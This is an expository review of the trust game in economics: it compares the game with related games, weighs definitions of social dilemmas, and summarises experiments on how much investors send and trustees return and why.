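In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Lim and Masuda (2023) distinguish the trust game from the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game by the order of moves. Players in those two games choose without knowing what the others have done, whereas the investor in the trust game moves first and becomes vulnerable to the trustee.

The sequential prisoner's dilemma adds this order of moves to the ordinary game, so the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. With the payoffs above, a self-interested second player defects whether the first player cooperates (earning $15 instead of $10) or defects ($5 instead of $0). The first player expects this and defects too, so they end with $5 each.

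Dunning and colleagues' trust game is the sequential prisoner's dilemma with one branch removed. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player can still cooperate after the first defects, which would give the first player $15 and the second nothing. In the trust game, an investor who holds back ends the game at once with $5 for each player, so the investor can disappoint the trustee but can't exploit them.

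The missing branch matters less than it might seem, because the first player in the sequential prisoner's dilemma profits from defecting against a cooperative second player only if that player would cooperate even after seeing the defection. If the second player copies the first, the first player gets $10 by cooperating and $5 by defecting, the same amounts an investor gets by trusting an honest trustee and by not trusting.

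Rosenthal's centipede game (1981) has a longer sequence of moves. The players take turns either stopping the game or passing. Passing makes the total larger but risks that the other player will stop on the next turn. Raub and colleagues note that the trust game is a centipede game with one turn for each player. Extending Dunning and colleagues' payoffs to two turns each could give the following game.

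| The game ends when | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first player stops on turn 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| the second player stops on turn 2 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| the first player stops on turn 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| the second player stops on turn 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| nobody stops | 15 | 15 | 30 |

On turn 4 the second player prefers $20 to $15 and stops. The first player expects this and stops on turn 3 to get $10 instead of $5. The second player therefore stops on turn 2 for $15, and the first player stops on turn 1. The same backward reasoning as in the trust game now costs the pair $20 instead of $10. If the other player would never stop, only the second player would gain by stopping, and only on the last turn. On each of their turns, the first player stops out of fear that the second player will stop next.

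In the gift-exchange game, an employer offers a wage and a worker then decides how hard to work. In its simplest form, the wage only moves money from employer to worker, and effort creates the wealth. Suppose that effort costing the worker $5 is worth $15 to the employer. If the employer pays $10 and the worker makes that effort, each ends up $5 better off. If the worker takes the wage and does nothing, the worker gains $10, the employer loses $10, and the $10 that the work would have added to their total wealth is never created. A selfish worker therefore lowers the total directly, unlike a selfish trustee in the investment game.

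In common-pool resource games, players take from a shared resource instead of contributing to one. Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) described herdsmen who share a pasture, and Dawes gives a numerical example. A pasture feeds ten bulls, one for each of ten herdsmen, and each bull weighs 1,000 pounds. If one herdsman adds an eleventh, each bull grows to only 900 pounds. That herdsman now has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the total weight of the cattle falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

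Dawes describes a laboratory version of the herdsmen's dilemma with poker chips. Three players each hold up a red or blue chip at the same time. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3 but costs all three players $1 each. Three blue chips earn everyone $1, and three red chips earn everyone nothing. Switching from blue to red always makes a player $1 better off and the group $1 worse off. In the trust game, the investor and trustee can fail to create a gain, whereas the herdsmen can ruin a good pasture they already have.

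The table compares the games on who gains by defecting against a cooperator, the order of moves, dominance, how defecting affects the total payoff, and whether the players have the same role. The binary trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and its sequential form use payoffs of 15, 10, 5 and 0.

| Game | Who gains by defecting against a cooperator | Order of moves | Is defection dominant? | Does defecting lower the total? | Same role for everyone? |
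|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game | Trustee | Investor, then trustee | For the trustee, weakly | Only if the investor does it | No |
| Binary trust game | Trustee | Investor, then trustee | For the trustee, weakly | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both players | At the same time | For both | Yes | Yes |
| Public goods game | Everyone | At the same time | For everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential prisoner's dilemma | Second player; first player only if the second would cooperate regardless | One after the other | For the second player, weakly | Yes | No |
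| Centipede game | Second player, on the last turn | In turns | For neither | Yes | No |
| Gift-exchange game | Worker; employer only if the worker would work hard regardless | Employer, then worker | For the worker, weakly | Only if the worker does it | No |
| Poker-chip game | Everyone | At the same time | For everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Nobody | At the same time | For neither | Yes if one hunter leaves; a second one leaving raises it | Yes |

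For the binary trust game, the entry on the total depends on these payoffs.

### Which games count as social dilemmas

Everyone agrees that the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are social dilemmas. Whether the trust game is one depends on the definition.

Dawes set two conditions for a social dilemma. First, each person must earn more by defecting than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, which makes defection a dominant strategy for everyone. Second, everyone must be better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Let D(m) be a defector's payoff and C(m) a cooperator's payoff when m people in a group of N cooperate. The conditions are then D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N).

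The investor in the trust game does not meet Dawes's condition that a player always earns more by defecting, because trusting an honest trustee earns more than holding back. Dawes's notation is also a poor fit. It uses one pair of payoff functions for the whole group and counts how many people cooperate, not which ones. In a trust game, the only cooperator could be either an investor who trusted a dishonest trustee or an honest trustee whom the investor did not trust, and the two would earn different amounts.

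Dawes defined a social dilemma by comparing each person's payoffs only with that person's other possible payoffs, because a definition based on the size of the harm people do to others would require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. His example is a pollution alert, during which some people drive and others ride bicycles through the exhaust fumes. Weighing a cyclist's clean air against a driver's convenience is hard, but it is much easier to say that each person would rather drive and would prefer a town where nobody drove to one where everybody did.

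This is a good argument against defining dilemmas by total wealth, but it does not show that defection must be dominant for everyone. Raub and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game whose solution for rational players is open to a Pareto improvement. This definition also compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, and the trust game meets it. The game also meets a looser definition from the online economics textbook CORE Econ, which requires only that people acting separately for their own ends reach a worse outcome than they could have reached by acting together.

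Raub and colleagues leave dominance out because they begin with exchange, where often only one side is tempted to defect, as when a seller already has the buyer's money. In their account, a social dilemma requires only that some of the people involved have an incentive to defect and that all of them end up worse off as a result. Requiring everyone to be tempted would exclude many ordinary purchases.

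With this flexibility, one has to know a game's solution to tell whether it is a social dilemma. Raub and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two co-authors choosing between software packages. If both choose A, each gets 4, and if both choose B, each gets 3. If they choose differently, the one with A gets 0 and the one with B gets 2. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. A theorist who expects players to settle on the equilibrium that is better for both will predict A and see no dilemma. A theorist who expects them to play safe will predict B, since against a partner equally likely to choose either package, B earns 2.5 on average and A earns 2. Under that prediction, the same game is a social dilemma. Requiring dominance avoids this disagreement.

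Van Lange and colleagues define social dilemmas more broadly still. Under their definition, a non-cooperative choice must be tempting to each person at least sometimes, and everyone must be worse off if all of them make it. They object that Dawes's conditions leave out chicken and the stag hunt, which contain the same conflict between individual and group interests. They also want the definition to account for time, because the benefit of selfish behaviour often arrives early and the damage late, as when overfishing ruins a fishing ground.

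The trust game appears to pass this test. Holding back is tempting to an investor who expects abuse, and it does pay better in that case. The only doubt is whether "tempting" is the right word for caution. The names are also easy to confuse, because the "Trust Dilemma" in Van Lange and colleagues' list is the stag hunt, not the trust game.

Even a broad definition of social dilemmas can exclude the trust game. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* uses a set of conditions for "generalized social dilemmas" that admits the stag hunt and even the harmony game, in which self-interest leads to mutual cooperation because cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. One condition is that when the two players choose differently, the defector must earn more than the cooperator. In Dunning and colleagues' trust game, an investor who holds back from an honest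 trustee earns $5, the same as the trustee, so the game falls outside the class. This happens because the conditions are written for two players with the same options.

Some recent papers on learning algorithms include this assumption in their definition of a social dilemma. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines social dilemmas as symmetrical two-player games, which excludes the trust game. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) allows the players' payoffs to differ but requires greed in both players or fear in both. The trust game meets neither condition, because only the trustee has greed and only the investor has fear. Yet these two motives are enough to stop trade completely, so the requirement seems hard to justify.

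*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* also requires 2R > T + S, meaning that cooperation must produce a larger total than exploitation. Even if we dropped the symmetry requirement and compared the sums of the two players' payoffs, the investment game would fail this condition, because the trustee's return does not change the total. Dunning and colleagues' game would meet it, because cooperation yields a total of $20 and exploitation $15. So one game would pass and the other fail, although both have the same order of payoffs and the same self-interested solution.

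Another definition uses only the players' total payoffs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) treats a game as a social dilemma if its price of anarchy is above 1. The price of anarchy is the largest total the players could reach divided by the total in their worst equilibrium. It is 40/20 = 2 in the investment game and 20/10 = 2 in Dunning and colleagues' tree.

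This test brings back the problem that Dawes wanted to avoid. Suppose two people have $10 each, and one can give up $1 so that the other receives $5. A self-interested person doesn't give, so together they keep $20 when they could have had $24, and the price of anarchy is 1.2. But giving would leave the giver worse off, so there is no outcome that both would prefer to keeping their $10. Most people would call this a question of generosity. In the trust game, by contrast, both players prefer (10, 10) to (5, 5), so the trustee as well as the investor has a reason to want the problem solved.

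Iterated elimination is a compromise between Dawes's dominance and Raub and colleagues' equilibrium. It first removes any choice that a player would never make, then removes any choice of the other player's that has become a mistake as a result. In the trust game, it first removes honouring trust. Trusting can then only lose money, so it removes that too. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI language models cooperate, uses this method to solve its four social dilemmas, one of which is a trust game.

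In *CoopEval*'s version of the trust game, the investor has already entrusted $1 and decides whether to entrust another $4. This change is probably meant to remove the tie that gives the standard game its extra Nash equilibria, because a trustee who already holds some of the investor's money always earns more by keeping it. *CoopEval* reports that the solution of each of its games is also the only Nash equilibrium.

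These disputes stem from a disagreement about what causes the loss. Most definitions attribute it to self-interest. In *The problem of social order*, van de Rijt and Macy (2009) review the research and argue that this is wrong, because rational altruists can also fail to do what is best for everyone, and egoism sometimes prevents that failure. They argue that the problem arises because people decide separately when their outcomes depend on one another.

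Altruism can lower total wealth. Suppose two people have $10 each, and each can give up all of it so that the other receives $5. If each cares only about the other's wealth, both give, and they end with $5 each. Two egoists would keep their $10 each. Altruism does not lower total wealth in the investment game, because money the investor sends grows and money the trustee returns keeps its value. An investor and a trustee who cared only about each other would reach the full $40, although they might disagree about who should keep it.

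The choice of definition affects how people read experiments. In a public goods game everyone faces the same incentives, so one cooperation rate describes the group and shows how much of the possible gain it made. A group that contributes 60% of its money gets 60% of the gain. A trust experiment needs two figures, the share that investors send and the share that trustees return. If investors send 60% of their money, the pairs make 60% of the possible gain, however much the trustees return. Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, warn that the trust game only looks like the prisoner's dilemma, because its players have different roles and trust and trustworthiness can evolve separately. Averaging the two shares into one cooperation rate would hide how much of the gain the pairs made and how fairly they divided it.

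## One-shot experiments: how much people send and return

Berg and colleagues ran the investment game with 32 pairs of University of Minnesota undergraduates. On average, investors sent $5.16 of their $10 (52%), and trustees returned $4.66 (30% of the tripled sum).

### The 1995 experiment

Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies*, copied the procedure that hid the players' choices from the experimenters. Investors and trustees sat in separate rooms. One at a time, each investor went to a private area, opened an envelope containing $10, left in it whatever they wanted to send and pocketed the rest, along with a marked key. A participant monitor carried the envelopes to a hallway, where a recorder noted the amounts and tripled them. Each trustee then took an envelope at random, kept what they wanted and left the rest inside. The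 investors used their keys to collect the returned envelopes from lettered mailboxes. The recorder could track what happened to each envelope but didn't know whose it was.

Thirty of the 32 investors sent something. Five sent all $10, six sent $5, and the other 19 sent amounts from $1 to $8. If trustees return a fixed share, investors maximise their average earnings by sending either everything or nothing, but only seven of the 32 did so.

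Trustees differed sharply. Of the 28 whose investor sent more than $1, 12 returned $0 or $1, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent. Only four fell in between, so the average return of $4.66 combines trustees who kept nearly everything with trustees who gave their investor a profit. EconPort's summary of the paper by Berg and colleagues gives the average as $4.56 in one place, but $4.66 fits the average investor loss of 50 cents reported on the same page.

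Investors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. Subtracting these investors from the totals shows that the other 19 who sent money sent $85 between them and got back only about $55. The experiment's average loss therefore came entirely from investors who sent amounts other than $5 or $10, though with so few investors at each amount, this pattern could easily be luck.

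### How much wealth the pairs created

The average pair ended with 20 + 2 × 5.16 = $30.32, roughly halfway between the $20 they would have had if the investor sent nothing and the $40 if the investor sent everything. Investors ended with $9.50 on average and trustees with $20.82. The trustees therefore collected the whole gain of $10.32, plus 50 cents of the investors' money.

| | Sent | Returned | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with | Total | Share of possible gain |
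|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested play | $0 | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 | 0% |
| 1995 experiment, no history | $5.16 | $4.66 | $9.50 | $20.82 | $30.32 | 52% |
| 1995 experiment, social history | $5.36 | $6.46 | $11.10 | $19.62 | $30.72 | 54% |

The 32 investors held back $155 between them, which cost the pairs $310 in gains they could have made. The theory predicts that every investor will send nothing, but the two who did so account for only $40 of that loss. The other $270 came from investors who sent part of their money.

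### Showing players what others had done

The last row of the table comes from a second treatment, called social history. Berg and colleagues gave 28 new pairs a report of what the first 32 had sent and returned, and had them play the same game once. They saw reasons why the report might raise or lower the amounts sent and returned. Investors might send less after seeing how many trustees had kept everything, or they might send $5 or $10 after seeing that those amounts had paid off. Trustees might find it easier to keep the money once they knew that others had, or they might feel more obliged to repay a generous investor.

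Investors sent $5.36 on average, only 20 cents more than before. Half of them now sent either $5 or $10, up from about a third, but the increase was not statistically significant. Trustees returned an average of $6.46, up from $4.66, a difference significant only at the 10% level, and the amounts they returned followed the amounts sent more closely. An investment of $10 now brought back $13.17.

The report raised the pair's total by 40 cents and the investor's earnings by $1.60, so nearly all of its effect was on how the players divided the money. The argument that selfish trustees lower total wealth depends on investors sending less when they expect selfishness. These investors read that earlier investors had lost money on average and that many trustees had returned little or nothing, but they did not send less.

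Jiang and colleagues repeated the treatment and extended it to five sessions. Players in each session after the first read a report on the previous one. The sessions took place in Montreal in 2007 and in Irvine, California, in 2015, with nine pairs in each. In Montreal, the average amount sent rose from $4.67 in the first session to $7.00 in the fifth, which raised the pairs' gain from 47% to 70% of the maximum. The share that trustees returned rose from 24% to 41%. In Irvine, players sent and returned the most in the first session, when they had no report to read. Both amounts fell over the next two sessions and then only partly recovered.

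Jiang and colleagues suggest that later trustees may have learned from the Irvine reports that most people do not repay. This is plausible, but the first Montreal trustees returned an even smaller share than the first Irvine trustees, and returns in Montreal then moved in the opposite direction from those in Irvine. The amounts sent and returned did not change significantly in either city between the first and second sessions, the comparison that matches the original experiment. With nine pairs in a session, one or two unusual people can change the average a lot.

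They also measured how alike the players' choices were, using entropy, which is zero when everyone makes the same choice and grows as choices spread out. In the original 1995 data, the history report lowered the entropy of the amounts sent from 3.14 to 2.88, so investors' choices became somewhat more alike. More similar choices do not necessarily mean more wealth, since the Irvine trustees also became more alike over the five sessions by returning less.

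### Trying to talk investors out of it

In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History: A Re-examination*, Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) tested whether investors sent money only because they had not thought through what the trustee would do. They changed how they presented the information and gave participants a questionnaire that prompted them to reason strategically. According to Jiang and colleagues, some treatments included graphs of the proportions that earlier trustees had returned, alongside the tables.

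None of the treatments reduced the amount invested, which surprised Ortmann and colleagues. They also reran earlier experiments that had suggested otherwise, and those results did not hold up. Simple confusion is therefore a poor explanation for the money sent. Investors may still have misjudged trustees, because they could understand why a trustee might keep the money yet underestimate how many would.

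### The average over many experiments

*Trust games*, a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin (2011), combined 162 replications of the investment game with more than 23,000 participants. *The determinants of trust* cites its finding that investors sent 50% of their money on average. So the 52% in the original experiment was typical, and pairs made about half the possible gain.

Individual studies vary a good deal around that average. In an earlier version of the meta-analysis, with 84 replications from 29 countries, Johnson and Mislin report that investors sent 31% in one study and 76% in another. Differences in how researchers ran the game explained about 40% of the variation in the amounts sent and 30% in the amounts returned.

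Some of those differences change how much wealth pairs create. Investors send less when they play against a simulated partner or when the experimenters pay participants at random instead of paying everyone. A researcher who saves money in either way will therefore measure a smaller gain from trust. Other features mainly affect how much trustees return. *Trust games* reports that trustees return less if they are students, if they play both roles or if the multiplier is lower.

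The algebra left open whether trustees become less reliable when there is more money to give up. The earlier version defines trustworthiness as the average amount returned divided by the average amount available, so a smaller pot does not automatically lower it. On that measure, trustees return a larger share at higher multipliers. The investor also needs a smaller share back to break even, so a higher multiplier helps the investor in both ways. This evidence is weaker than a single experiment that varied the multiplier at random, because studies with different multipliers also differ in other ways.

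On average, trustees return about as much as investors send. *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts* reports that trustees usually return 30% to 40% of the tripled money, and the investor needs a third of it to break even. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote Colin Camerer's conclusion from his 2003 survey of experiments that the return to trust is around zero. They add that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments.

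The average investor therefore gains almost nothing by sending money, while the pair gains $2 for every dollar sent. If investors expected trustees to return slightly less, sending money would look like a mistake.

### Newer and larger samples

Most of these experiments used students, but *The determinants of trust* reports results from representative samples in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, investors sent 6 of their 10 units of currency. Forty percent sent exactly half, 28% sent everything and 5% sent nothing. In Japan, 17% sent one unit or less, compared with 6% in the other countries.

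Each trustee in these samples stated in advance how much they would return for every amount the investor might send. On average they returned 34% of the money available, and one of the two most common choices was to return exactly what the investor had sent. These trustees were not especially selfish, but many returned too little for investors to profit from trusting them.

Players were far more cautious in two experiments on a mobile platform, reported in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*. Investors sent 29% of their money in one experiment and 38% in the other, and trustees returned on average only 60% and 47% of the amount invested. The paper suggests that trustees returned less because they had no starting sum of their own. If so, the many researchers who leave out this sum to save money could be getting lower measures of trustworthiness.

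*Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025), a more recent meta-analysis, covers 68 studies in which people played with the same partner several times, so it does not update the averages for one-shot play.

### When most trustees keep everything

Trustees were much less generous in a binary game that Cox and Deck (2005) ran in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*. According to EconPort's *Trust Game*, each player started with $5. The investor could keep the $5 or send all of it, in which case it became $15. The trustee could then keep the $15 or return half. Returning half left the investor with $7.50 and the trustee with $12.50, while keeping it all left the investor with nothing and the trustee with $20.

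Seventeen of the 30 investors sent their money, and 13 of the 17 trustees kept everything. Investors needed a two-thirds chance of repayment to break even, but only 4 of the 17 trustees (24%) repaid them. Those who sent their money ended with $1.76 on average, when they could have kept $5.

The 30 pairs nevertheless made 57% of the possible gain, slightly more than the pairs in the original investment game. Abuse does not change the total in this version, since the players hold $20 between them whether or not the trustee repays. On average, a pair ended with $15.67, of which the trustee had $12.50 and the investor $3.17.

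| Experiment | Share of the possible gain made | Returned per dollar sent |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, no history | 52% | $0.90 |
| Berg and colleagues, social history | 54% | $1.21 |
| Mobile platform, first experiment | 29% | $0.60 |
| Mobile platform, second experiment | 38% | $0.47 |
| Cox and Deck, binary game | 57% | $0.35 |

The pairs that made the largest share of the gain in this table had the least trustworthy trustees. This can happen because investors decide how much to send before they know how much they will get back. The 17 investors would probably not send their money again after seeing the results.

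The binary game itself may be part of the explanation, because a trustee who would have returned $5 or $6 had to choose between returning $7.50 and returning nothing. Cox and Deck instead attribute the difference to social distance, meaning how well the procedure hides a player's choices from other people. They compared 692 participants in 11 treatments and found that whether trustees repay trust depends on social distance and not on the size of the payoffs. In their double-blind procedure, nobody could connect a trustee with a choice, while in the single-blind procedure of many other trust games, the experimenters could.

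Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis seems to contradict this, since it found no significant effect of double-blind procedures. Both findings may hold, because the meta-analysis excluded binary games. Cox and Deck also varied the procedure within one research programme, whereas a comparison across laboratories can miss an effect that other differences obscure. But the original investment game was double-blind too, and 12 of its 32 trustees still returned more than their investor had sent, so anonymity from the experimenter cannot be enough to make most people keep everything.

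### What a single anonymous round can show

Some trustees are self-interested and others are not. Many in these experiments returned money they could safely have kept, but 12 in the 1995 experiment returned a dollar or less.

The amounts alone are not enough to determine players' motives, because an investor may send money out of generosity as well as trust. People also might not take the same risk with more to lose. Johnson and Mislin cite an experiment in rural Bangladesh that found some evidence that people trust less as the stakes rise.

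Anonymous play also measures a particular kind of trust, the willingness to rely on a stranger one knows nothing about. Johnson and Mislin found that investors in Africa send less than investors in North America. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), object to reading this as a difference in how trusting people are. They note that more than 68% of the studies in the meta-analysis used samples from North America or Europe, which have 17% of the world's people. In many other societies, they argue, people build trust through close and lasting relationships, which the anonymous game excludes. A low amount sent to an anonymous partner may therefore be a poor guide to how much wealth the same person would create by trading with a cousin or a neighbour.

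## Experiments on motives: why people send and return money

An investor may send money out of generosity as well as trust, and a trustee's motives for returning money are just as hard to identify. A trustee who receives $15 and returns $7 may want to repay a favour, or may dislike having $25 while the investor has $5. The investor's motives affect how much wealth pairs create, because an investor who sends money only in the hope of a return will stop once trustees seem dishonest, while a generous investor may continue.

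Economists use the dictator game to separate these motives. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who makes no decisions. The first player can't get anything back, so a gift in this game can't be an act of trust.

### Cox's three games

In 2000, Cox had University of Arizona students play either the investment game or one of two dictator games based on it.

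- The investment game followed the rules of Berg and colleagues, with $10 each and a multiplier of 3. It had 32 pairs.
- In the passive-trustee game, 30 investors faced the same choice, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent, but the trustees could not return any of it.
- In the passive-investor game, 32 trustees could return money that nobody had chosen to send. Cox copied the sums from the investment game. If an investor there had sent $6, one pair in this game started with $4 and $28, and the player with $28 could give some of it to the player with $4. Cox did not tell these players that the sums came from other people's choices.

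Investors in the passive-trustee game may send money out of generosity, but not out of trust, because the trustee cannot repay them. Cox measures trust as any extra money investors send when the trustee can repay. Trustees in the passive-investor game face the same gap in wealth as those in the investment game but have no favour to repay. Cox therefore measures reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness, as any extra money trustees return in the investment game.

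| Average per player | Investment game | Game with the other player passive |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by investors | $5.97 | $3.63 |
| Returned by trustees | $4.94 | $2.06 |

Investors sent $2.34 more when the trustee could repay them. If the possibility of repayment made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Trustees returned $2.88 more when an investor had chosen to send the money, but the evidence for this gap is weaker. Of Cox's three tests comparing the two groups of trustees, one found a difference at the 5% level, one only at the 10% level, and one found no significant difference, though a regression that allowed for the amount sent also supported reciprocity.

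Taken at face value, these results suggest that about 60% of the money investors sent was a gift, so wealth depends less on trustees than the theory implies. Investors in the passive-trustee game knew that nothing would come back, as if every trustee were certain to be selfish, yet pairs ended with an average of $27.26 instead of $20. Pairs in the investment game averaged $31.94. Generosity therefore added $7.26 to the average pair's wealth, and the prospect of repayment added another $4.68.

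This subtraction assumes that trust adds to generosity, which may not be true. One of Cox's referees pointed out that an investor might send less when the trustee has a choice, because it hurts more to lose money to someone who could have returned it. Cox's figure for trust would then be too low. Ashraf et al. had 359 students in Moscow, Cape Town and Boston play both the trust game and dictator games. In their study, 24 investors sent less in the trust game than in a dictator game with the same tripling.

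The figure could also be too high. Brülhart and Usunier (2008), in *Verified Trust*, argue that people may send money partly out of curiosity about what happens next, and only the investment game has a next step. Players may also not see the games as versions of the same game. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, found that people perceive the same game quite differently, and that their perception depends on the order in which they meet the games. Order also affected the amounts sent in the three-country experiment, where investors who began with the dictator games later sent 37 of their 100 units, while those who began with the trust game sent 52.

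Estimates vary widely on how much of the money sent is a gift. In the experiments that Brülhart and Usunier reviewed, dictators gave between 55% and 97% of what investors sent in the matching trust game.

### Repeating the games online

In *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020) repeated Cox's games with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They kept the same number of pairs but cut the starting sums from $10 to $1. Investors sent 62 cents when the trustee could repay them and 36 cents when the trustee could not, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Trustees returned 63 cents when an investor had chosen to send the money and 54 cents when nobody had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

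To make the two experiments comparable, the table below shows the money sent as a share of the investor's starting sum and the money returned as a share of what the trustee received.

| | Sent, trustee can repay | Sent, trustee passive | Returned, investor chose to send | Returned, investor passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 60% | 36% | 28% | 12% |
| Mayo and colleagues | 62% | 36% | 34% | 29% |

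Investors behaved almost identically in the two experiments. The online trustees repaid investors slightly more generously than Cox's students had. They also gave more than twice as large a share as the students to investors who had done nothing for them, so measured reciprocity was smaller online.

*How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity: A Replication* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among Americans on Prolific, another online platform. Investors sent less money when trustees could not return any. Trustees who received money automatically did not return significantly less than trustees whose investors had decided to send it.

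Mayo and colleagues examined whether the online setting could explain the result. About half of the people who began the experiment never finished it, but dropouts followed a similar pattern in the game that replicated and the one that did not. Differences in how well people understood the instructions did not explain the result either. Weak signs of reciprocity reappeared when the analysis controlled for how long trustees had waited and how quickly they decided. The experiment had both lower stakes and an online setting, so either could be responsible. To separate the two, Mayo (2023) registered a plan, *Revisiting Trust and Reciprocity*, to run $1 games both in person and online, but the registry entry lists no results.

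Measuring reciprocity is further complicated because the amount an investor sends also determines how unequal the players are when the trustee's turn comes. In *Trust and reciprocity*, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015) collected choices for every possible amount, which let them account for this inequality, and they found evidence of reciprocity after doing so.

Ashraf et al. found less evidence for reciprocity as a motive. They used each trustee's choice in a dictator game to calculate how much that person would have to return in the trust game to divide the money in the same proportions. Once they included this amount in their analysis, reciprocity explained nothing further.

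Researchers have not settled how much trustees care about repaying kindness for its own sake. An investor who wants a profit only needs to know how much trustees return, which was 83 cents per dollar sent in Cox's investment game and $1.02 in the online version.

### Do investors send more to poorer trustees?

Brülhart and Usunier (2012), in *Does the trust game measure trust?*, looked for generosity within the investment game itself. Their investors, students at the University of Lausanne, had 10 Swiss francs to send or keep. Trustees started with 0, 10 or 20 francs, and investors knew how much their trustee had. An investor who sends money out of concern for the trustee should send more to one who has nothing.

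Investors sent about one more centime for each extra franc the trustee had, which is practically zero and in the wrong direction for the generosity account. The result was the same among the 50 investors who each played with a poor trustee and a rich one at the same time, so differences between investors can't explain it.

The investors were unusually trusting and the trustees unusually honest. Investors sent 7.04 of their 10 francs on average, so the pairs achieved 70% of the possible gain, and trustees returned about 1.57 francs for each franc sent.

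The test rules out only some kinds of generosity. Sending a franc raises the pair's total by two francs whether the trustee is rich or poor, so an investor who wanted to maximize the total would treat both alike. Investors might also feel sorry for poor trustees but expect rich ones to return more, and these two effects could cancel out. In the longer 2008 version, Brülhart and Usunier asked investors what they expected back and found signs that they expected more from the rich. Once they allowed for expectations, generosity played a small part. Investors who expected larger returns also sent more, as the trust account predicts.

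Ashraf et al. give a similar ranking. Personal characteristics such as age, sex and attitude to risk, together with the order of the games, explained 15% of the variation in the amounts sent. Adding the share each investor expected back raised this to 58%, while adding the investor's gift in the tripled dictator game instead raised it only to 31%. The comparison may overstate the role of expectations, because people who have decided to send a lot may then report high expected returns to justify it, and they were not paid for accurate forecasts.

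### A trustee who dislikes being ahead

Cox's passive-investor game was meant to catch trustees who share because they dislike unequal outcomes. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put this dislike into a formula in 1999. A player who is ahead loses β for every dollar of the gap between the two players, and a player who is behind loses α for every dollar. For a trustee who is ahead,

utility = trustee's money − β × (trustee's money − investor's money)

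Suppose both players start with $10, the multiplier is 3 and the investor sends s. The trustee then holds 10 + 3s and the investor 10 − s, a gap of 4s. Returning one dollar leaves the trustee with a dollar less and the investor with a dollar more, which narrows the gap by $2. The trustee gains 2β from the smaller gap and loses 1, so returning the dollar is worthwhile if β is above 1/2.

The same calculation applies to each further dollar until r = 2s, when both players have 10 + s. The trustee stops there because returning another dollar would leave the trustee with less than the investor. A trustee with β below 1/2 returns nothing.

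Let p be the share of trustees with β above 1/2. An investor who cares only about money and cannot tell the two kinds of trustee apart faces the same gamble on an even split as before. If p is above 1/2, the gamble pays on average, so even this selfish investor sends all $10, and the pair ends with $40. If p is below 1/2, the investor sends nothing.

The trustee's starting sum changes these results. If the trustee starts with nothing and the investor sends $5, the players hold $15 and $5, and returning $5 makes them equal but leaves the investor with no profit. If the investor sends all $10, a fair trustee returns $15, so the investor profits on average only if p is above two thirds. This gives some support to the suggestion from the mobile-platform experiments that trustees return less when they have no starting sum.

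Real trustees often depart from the formula. Thirteen of Cox's trustees received the full $30. Three returned $20, the equal split, and four returned nothing, but the other six returned amounts in between, which the formula allows only if β is exactly 1/2. In the passive-investor game, the 13 trustees with the same sums faced the same gap in wealth, yet only one returned $10 or more, compared with five in the investment game. Mayo and colleagues had 14 trustees who received the full $3, and only one returned the $2 that would have made the players equal.

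Dislike of inequality leads trustees to share, but it can also lower total wealth by making investors more cautious. If the trustee keeps everything, an investor who sent s is s poorer and 4s behind the trustee. With α = 0.5, being behind feels like losing another 2s, so the whole loss feels like 3s, while an equal split gains the investor only s. This investor will send money only if p, the probability of an equal split, is above three quarters.

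### Fear of betrayal

People may also mind losing money to a person more than losing it to bad luck. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested this by asking investors how likely a good outcome had to be for them to give up a sure payoff. If the investor kept the money, each player got $10. If the investor trusted, the trustee could split $30 evenly or keep $22 and leave the investor $8. In a matching game, chance chose between these two outcomes.

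An investor who looked only at average earnings would invest if the chance of a good outcome were at least 2/7, or about 29%. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) report in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* that people demanded a chance of 37% on average when a lottery decided the outcome and 54% when a trustee did. Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the difference, since the amounts at stake were the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal aversion.

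In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States were less willing to take a risk when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, the gap was 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. Fetchenhauer and Dunning mention a later study that only partly replicated the original finding.

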